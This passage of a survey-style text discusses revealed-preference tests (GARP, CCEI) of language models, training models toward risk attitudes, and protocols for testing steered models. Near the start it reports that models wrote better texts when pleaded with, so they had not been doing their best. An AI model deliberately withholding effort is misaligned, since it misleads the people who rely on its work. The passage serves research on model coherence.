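| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference to the texts, even when the gaps in utility were larger. The pleas for effort did improve the texts, so the models had not been doing their best. They therefore weren't acting like utility maximizers that lose nothing by trying harder, which would also show equal effort because they would do their best for any good outcome.

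*Do LLMs Have Desires?* (2026), the researchers' plain-language account, concludes that preferences inferred from paired choices don't motivate models the way desires motivate humans. A reader objected that the models could probably tell the competition was fake. The reply was that the models' writing did change under the same framing when the outcomes were harmful, and that their written reasoning rarely showed any suspicion that the competition was fake.

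Another reader pointed to *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), which found that models' reports of their motivation matched their choices between tasks. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* responds that a model that says it likes a task may just be predicting that it will do well, whereas the paper's own experiment held the task fixed and varied only the outcome.

These results limit what fitted utilities can predict, but they don't show that the paired choices lack an ordering. Preferences may also affect some behaviours but not others. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and co-authors in which preferences matched models' donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

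### Reading utilities from the scores behind an answer

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) avoided repeated sampling where they could by calculating the odds of each choice from the model's scores. A model scores every candidate word or word fragment before producing one. At a temperature of 1, the difference between the scores of "A" and "B" is the logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B. Yamin and colleagues fitted a logit model of the same form to diagnostic choices, whereas Buchanan and Foster could read the scores directly. When a model's scores were unavailable, as with GPT-4o, they usually had to estimate the odds from repeated answers.

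Twelve models chose between investments with stated average returns and standard deviations. The table describes the six diagnostics, each of which ranges from 0 to 1.

| Diagnostic | What a perfect score means | Range across 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model always gives one of the permitted answers | 0.758–1.000 |
| Monotonicity | It prefers investments with higher returns and lower risk | 1.000 |
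| Continuity | Its preference passes through indifference as an investment gradually improves | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | When it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C | 0.857–1.000 |
| Reflexivity | It gives identical investments equal odds whatever their labels | 0.000–0.836 |
| Independence | Adding a clearly worse third option leaves the odds between the other two unchanged | 0.122–0.920 |

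Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models are coherent about economic content but sensitive to features that should be irrelevant. The models responded sensibly to returns and risk and rarely made cyclic choices, though Claude 4.5 Haiku did so in one of seven cases where its first two choices implied a third. But the odds of a model choosing one investment over another often depended on an option's position or on the presence of a third investment that nobody should want. An independence score of 0.5 corresponds to a threefold change in the odds.

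Such a change need not reverse a preference. If the odds in favour of an investment rise from 3:1 to 9:1, the model still prefers it. The model's ranking of options can therefore stay the same while the strength of its preferences changes, and reversals are likely only near indifference. However, the researchers averaged over both orders of presentation before scoring monotonicity, continuity, transitivity and independence, so a user who presents the options in only one order may get less coherent choices.

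### Measuring coherence after retraining

Unlike the assembly experiment, this study repeated its coherence tests on retrained models. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama-3.1-8B toward the utility function

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where μ is the average return, σ is the standard deviation and a larger β means more aversion to risk. One target was nearly neutral toward risk, with β = 0.0001, and the other was more cautious, with β = 0.0045. For example, the near-neutral target prefers a 12 percent return with a standard deviation of 40 percent to a 6 percent return with a standard deviation of 10 percent, while the cautious target prefers the safer investment.

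On new pairs of investments, the retrained models' choices implied values of 0.000087 and 0.00456, very close to the targets. An earlier version of the training focused mainly on matching differences in utility, and the final version added penalties for several kinds of inconsistency.

| Diagnostic | Original model | Near-neutral, earlier training | Near-neutral, final training | Cautious, earlier training | Cautious, final training |
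|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 0.994 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.958 |
| Reflexivity | 0.836 | 0.606 | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.987 |
| Independence | 0.920 | 0.355 | 0.948 | 0.587 | 0.800 |

The earlier training already produced the intended attitude to risk with almost no preference cycles, but it made both models more sensitive to an irrelevant third option than the original model had been.

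The final training restored much of that stability, but it made the cautious model's choices slightly less consistent. They formed cycles in five of 120 cases where the first two choices implied a third. The near-neutral model's final training also used more examples and more passes through them, so the penalties may not explain all of its improvement. Both models answered the same kind of investment question they had trained on, using a single letter. It is still unknown whether the new attitudes would persist if the models reasoned first, or extend to other decisions about money.

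## How to test a steered model, and what a pass would show

Buchanan and Foster's earlier training left almost no cycles in a model's choices, but made those choices more sensitive to an option that nobody should want. A developer who trains a model for consistency may get only the kind that the training measured. Andrews therefore proposes basing both training and evaluation on tests that cover everything a given standard of rationality implies for the choices at hand.

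### Turning the axioms into a training signal

These tests come from representation theorems, such as Afriat's, which show that choices obey certain axioms exactly when some well-defined objective explains them. A developer would invent budgets, give the model a role, ask it to divide each budget, and then compute a penalty of 1 − CCEI from its choices. The penalty is 0 for fully consistent choices and 0.20 for the pair of choices with a CCEI of 0.80. The developer can use the penalty as an evaluation score or train the model to reduce it. Andrews would include several wordings of the same problem, so that contradictions between them count against the model. Andrews also suggests that a second model could look for budgets on which the first does badly.

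Exact ties in cost can cause the CCEI, and therefore the penalty, to miss a GARP violation. By Andrews's lemma, such ties have zero probability if the researcher draws each set of prices independently from a continuous range and either fixes income or draws it independently of prices, and if the model spends its whole budget and each choice depends only on the prices and income in its own question.

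The proof first shows that ties have zero probability. A bundle xₛ from one question ties in another question t only if pₜ · xₛ equals the income wₜ. With two goods, the prices that satisfy this equation form a line, and a randomly drawn pair of prices will almost surely miss it. Without ties, every link in a violating cycle is strict, meaning that the next bundle costs less than the budget that could have bought it. Let ρ be the largest ratio of that cost to that budget in the cycle. Then ρ is below 1, and the cycle survives at every efficiency level above ρ, so the CCEI cannot exceed ρ.

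Language model experiments can easily break these conditions. Prices rounded to one decimal place can tie, so the researcher should keep more decimals. Earlier questions may also influence the model's later choices if they remain in its context.

### Training on consistent data instead

Aguiar and Kashaev object that a penalty could affect training in unexpected ways and that someone has to choose its weight. Instead, they put the theory into the training data, using Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts series of numbers.

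They created 50,000 artificial consumers, each facing 50 budgets over three goods. For each budget, a program drew random bundles until it found one that kept the consumer's choices consistent with GARP, up to a maximum number of tries. After training on 40,000 of these consumers, the model predicted the later choices of the 154 people in Ahn and colleagues' experiment from each person's first 35 choices and the prices in the remaining budgets. The table shows the average distance between predicted and actual bundles.

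| Choices predicted | Random division | Chronos-2 before training | Chronos-2 after training | Reduction from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next 1 | 31.48 | 20.53 | 14.09 | 31% |
| Next 5 | 29.98 | 16.97 | 14.04 | 17% |
| Next 10 | 29.75 | 16.83 | 13.92 | 17% |
| Next 15 | 29.95 | 17.29 | 14.23 | 18% |

Over ten choices, training improved the predictions for 121 of the 154 people, although most of them had failed GARP. People with a higher CCEI were easier to predict, with a correlation of 0.456.

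It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the artificial consumers' consistency. They also spent exactly their whole budget and tended to buy less of a good when it was expensive, as would consumers who divided their spending at random. Training a model on such random consumers would have helped show whether consistency mattered, but Aguiar and Kashaev compared the trained model only with the original and with random divisions of spending. Chronos-2 also forecasts other people's choices and makes none of its own. The result suggests that consistent data can help a model predict buyers, but not that such data would make a steered language model coherent.

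### What a pass is worth after training

Simple patterns such as keeping everything or always splitting equally have a penalty of zero. If a developer steers a model toward generosity and then trains it to reduce the penalty, the model may become consistent by moving toward whichever of these patterns is closest to its existing behavior, even if that means keeping everything. The developer therefore has to measure fidelity again after training. Andrews presents the penalties as a complement to other training signals for the same reason.

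If a trained model passes on familiar kinds of budgets, that mainly shows that the training worked. Yamin and colleagues' models, for example, often made mistakes again when the costs came in an unfamiliar form. Passing on questions with new goods, more goods or a new format is better evidence that the choices come from a preference ordering. The developer should keep some of these questions out of training altogether, including any that a second model finds by searching for weaknesses.

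### A protocol for one steered model

Suppose a model advises a city on road spending and is instructed to put safety first. It divides points among three funds, for safer junctions, faster journeys and street trees. A point is worth a different amount in each fund, between $0.10 and $1. The junction fund represents the assigned value, and the journey fund represents a rival value. Money is finely divisible, and more of it in any fund is plausibly better. With three funds, choices can also form a cycle even when no two of them conflict.

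The researcher draws the rates at random for each of 50 questions and varies the number of points, so that the budgets cross. They must cross in the region where the model actually chooses. To check this, the researcher runs a pilot, resamples the answers, and adds or replaces budgets until most of the resampled sets fail GARP. The steered dictator games lacked this step, and their nested budgets could hardly produce a contradiction.

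The researcher asks each question in a new conversation, so that the model can't stay consistent by copying its earlier answers. This tests whether the steering alone produces the same ordering each time. They then repeat the full set, perhaps 20 times, at the temperature people will use, to see how much the scores vary.

The scores need several comparisons on the same budgets.

| Comparison group | What it helps the researcher judge |
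|---|---|
| The same model without steering | Whether the format or the arithmetic causes the contradictions |
| Random divisions | Whether the budgets can expose incoherence at all |
| Resampled answers of the steered model | Whether they can expose it within the range that steering leaves |
| Programs that follow simple rules | Whether a rule explains the choices as well as an ordering does |

Researchers have usually run the comparison with random divisions, as Chen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues did. The other groups matter more for a steered model because its choices may be narrow, repetitive or both.

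### Pooling choices across wordings and settings

To test whether two wordings of the same steering produce the same ordering, a researcher can pool the choices made under both and apply GARP to the combined data. If the model has a CCEI of 1 under each wording but 0.80 in the pooled data, the wording changed its revealed preferences.

The same test can also be applied to the steered and unsteered choices together, to look for a change in preferences. If each set is consistent on its own but the pooled set isn't, the steering has changed the model's preference ordering. A contradiction in the pooled set is then evidence that the steering worked, whereas a contradiction within either set would be evidence of incoherence.

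Choices pooled from a steered and an unsteered model can pass the test even when the steering had a large effect. In this example, the unsteered model keeps everything, and the steered model spends half its points on another person. Each bundle lists the model's own dollars first.

| Prices (own, other's) | Points | Unsteered choice | Steered choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 100 | (100, 0) | (50, 25) |
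| 2, 1 | 100 | (50, 0) | (25, 50) |
| 1, 1 | 90 | (90, 0) | (45, 45) |

The four choices in the first two rows satisfy GARP together. Both bundles in a row cost the full budget, so a single decision maker could be indifferent between them, and no strict preference between the rows is part of a cycle. The choices in the third row violate GARP, which reveals the change. The unsteered model chose (90, 0) when (50, 25) would have cost only 75 of its 90 points, while the steered model chose (50, 25) when (90, 0) would have cost only 90 of its 100. The pooled CCEI is 0.90. A researcher should therefore use budgets with different incomes and also compare the average choices on identical budgets, which would have shown the difference immediately.

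Pooled data contain more choices than either half, so when choices are noisy, the pooled data will often score lower even if the wording has no effect. To allow for this, the researcher can assign budgets to the two wordings at random, compute the CCEI for each wording and average the two. Shuffling the wording labels thousands of times and recomputing the average each time shows the range of averages to expect if the wording makes no difference. If the real average is higher than 95 percent of the shuffled ones, the wording probably matters. The same procedure works for steered and unsteered choices, and Seror's partition into types extends the idea to many settings at once.

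When the target is precise, pooling can also test whether the model follows it. Suppose the instruction is to spend half the points on junctions and a quarter on each of the other funds. A program can apply this rule to new budgets, and the researcher can pool its choices with the model's. If the pooled choices clearly contradict each other, the model is following some other ordering, even if its own choices are consistent.

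### Predicting choices the model has not yet made

Ajayi and colleagues argue that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, and that the real test is whether the values extend to new cases. They fitted utilities to 80 percent of the pairs and tried to predict the rest. Aguiar and Kashaev split each person's choices into 35 known and 15 held-out ones, a method that would suit a steered model just as well.

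Varian showed that GARP can be used to make predictions without a formula for utility. Suppose a model splits 100 points equally between itself and another person. At prices of (1, 2) points per dollar, this buys $50 for itself and $25 for the other person, or (50, 25). At prices of (2, 1), it buys (25, 50). The model then gets 75 points to spend at prices of (1, 1). If it kept more than $50, its new bundle would have cost less than 100 points at the first prices, so its first choice would imply that it prefers (50, 25) to the new bundle. But it could also afford (50, 25) now, so choosing the new bundle would contradict that preference. The second choice similarly rules out keeping less than $25. GARP therefore predicts that the model will keep between $25 and $50.

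A model that divided the 75 points at random would land in this range a third of the time, so one correct prediction is weak evidence. Ten correct predictions of similar difficulty would happen by luck about once in 59,000 tries. The range contains every choice that keeps the data consistent, so any choice outside it violates GARP. A fitted formula can predict a narrower range, but a choice outside that range may mean only that the formula was wrong, not that the model is inconsistent.

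### When a simple rule explains the choices

A model that spends a third of its points on each of the three road funds passes GARP, because its choices maximize the product of the three amounts. The model may value the funds that way, or it may be dividing its points evenly among whatever items the question lists. Both explanations predict the same choices on every budget of this kind, so testing more of them wouldn't show which is right.

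Changing the list without changing the possible outcomes would distinguish a model that ranks outcomes by the product of the three totals from one that divides its points evenly among the listed items. If the question lists two accounts that both pay into the junction fund at the same rate, the first model should still spend a third of its points on junctions, while the second will spend half. Restating the prices, renaming the funds or changing their order can expose other rules in the same way. The researcher then adds up the money in each fund and pools the choices from all versions.

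Some rules concern outcomes directly, such as always giving two people the same number of dollars. Changing the wording can't distinguish this rule from an ordering that puts the worse-off person first, because both lead to the same choice every time. The difference therefore doesn't matter for predicting the model's choices.

Obedience to the prompt is another possible explanation. Gilg and colleagues found an activation vector that moved the chance of choosing a task from about 5 to 95 percent on average across six personas, but they note that it might track compliance with the persona prompt instead of the model's preferences. For a fixed persona, the two explanations often predict the same choices. They differ more on questions that the persona's description leaves open, so a test should include some of those.

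### Whether choices can be consistent in themselves

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. In one of his examples, a dinner guest leaves the last apple in the basket but takes an apple when there are two. These choices violate the weak axiom, because the guest chose nothing over an apple in the first case and the same apple over nothing in the second, but politeness explains both.

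*External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) shows how to adapt revealed preference theory to choices constrained by norms. The researcher lists the options that a norm forbids in each menu and compares the chosen option only with the permitted ones. If politeness forbids taking the last apple, leaving it doesn't show whether the guest likes apples, so it doesn't contradict taking one when there are several. The researcher can then use modified axioms to test whether some preference ordering explains the choices, given the norm.

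Their method accepts any list of forbidden options, so a researcher who wrote the list after seeing the choices could explain all of them by supposing that the norm forbade everything the model rejected. But with a prompted model, the researcher has the instruction and can write down what it forbids before the test. Steering thus supplies the outside reference that Sen asks for. Sen (2012), in *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, also grants that consistency conditions are still worth using for practical reasons.

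A menu can also carry information. In another of Sen's examples, a person accepts an invitation to tea with a distant acquaintance but stays away if the host also offers cocaine, because the person learns something about the host from the offer. A road adviser might similarly take a generous rate for the journey fund as a sign that the city favours that fund. Telling the model that a computer drew the rates at random would reduce this problem.

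### What beliefs and causes add

*Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (Hausman, 2000) calls the notion of revealed preference unclear and recommends abandoning it. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) traces partly to Hausman the objection that choices reveal preferences only to someone who knows the chooser's beliefs. In an example Beck takes from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi after mistaking it for avocado. Inferring that Sam likes wasabi would lead to bad predictions. Similarly, a model that advises on road spending and allocates little money to junctions may care little about safety, or it may believe that the money wouldn't prevent accidents.

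Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, replies that we need to mention beliefs only when we describe the options. If we say Sam chose "what looked like avocado", the choice still reveals a preference. Beck answers that we can't know which believed features belong in the description without knowing what motivates the chooser. Researchers can test part of this in a model by stating what the money will achieve, asking the model what it expects, and changing one feature at a time to see which ones affect its choices.

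Andrews suggests testing beliefs and preferences together, using a theorem by Echenique and Saito. A model divides its budget among claims that each pay out if a particular event happens. The choices pass if a single set of probabilities and a single concave utility function for money explain all of them. Andrews found no such test on choices by language models. A pass would rest on the assumption that a given amount of money is worth the same to the model whichever event happens. Without that assumption, a cautious model that buys many claims that pay out after a flood may think a flood is likely, or may think money would be more useful after one.

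The other main objection is that if a preference is only a pattern in choices, it can't cause those choices. Buchanan and Foster seem to offer a way around this, because they can read the scores that produce a model's answer. They prove that a model's sampling rule is equivalent to adding random noise to each score and picking the highest total, with the temperature setting the amount of noise, so the rule is a logit model. But the equivalence holds for any scores, including scores that favour A over B in one question, B over C in the next and C over A in a third. The scores cause each answer, but we still need tests across questions to find out whether one ordering of outcomes lies behind them.

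Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that preferences can explain choices by unifying them, without citing what caused the choices. One could similarly reply that an ordering is useful for overseeing a model if it predicts what the model will do. A city can use such an ordering to predict how its adviser will divide next year's budget, whatever computation produces the ordering. Ajayi and colleagues likewise tie trust to being able to predict one choice from another.

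Beck describes a case that shows the limits of this reply. Someone drinks coffee on ordinary days but tea before important meetings, to stay calm. An observer who has seen only ordinary days will rank coffee above tea, and this ranking will predict every choice until the first important meeting. A safety-steered adviser might similarly rank junctions above journeys in every test, then reverse the order when a deadline approaches. An ordering that predicts the adviser's answers to held-out questions is enough for oversight in circumstances like those tested. To rely on it elsewhere, the city would need wider tests or evidence about how the adviser makes its choices.

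### Tests that nobody had run

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) treats revealed preference tests of language models as useful diagnostics, but not as evidence of the kind of stable utility function that welfare economics uses. The results depend too much on the prompt, the model, its version and the type of question.

Rawat's survey, dated March 2026, also reports that no study had applied GARP or SARP directly to models trained with methods that allow for cyclic preferences. Developers commonly train models on people's comparisons of two answers by first fitting a score to each answer with a logit model. Like Thurstonian utilities, these scores can't reproduce a cycle in the people's majority preferences. Some newer methods allow for such cycles because they don't assume that each answer has a score. They treat training as a game between two models, each trained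 to give the answer that people would prefer.

Chen and colleagues and others had tested ordinary chatbots, so this claim is narrower than saying that nobody had tested trained models. But a consistency test could be most informative for the newer methods, because the preferences they learn from may themselves be cyclic. A researcher could train two copies of one model on the same comparisons, one with scores and one with the game, and give both the same crossing budgets.
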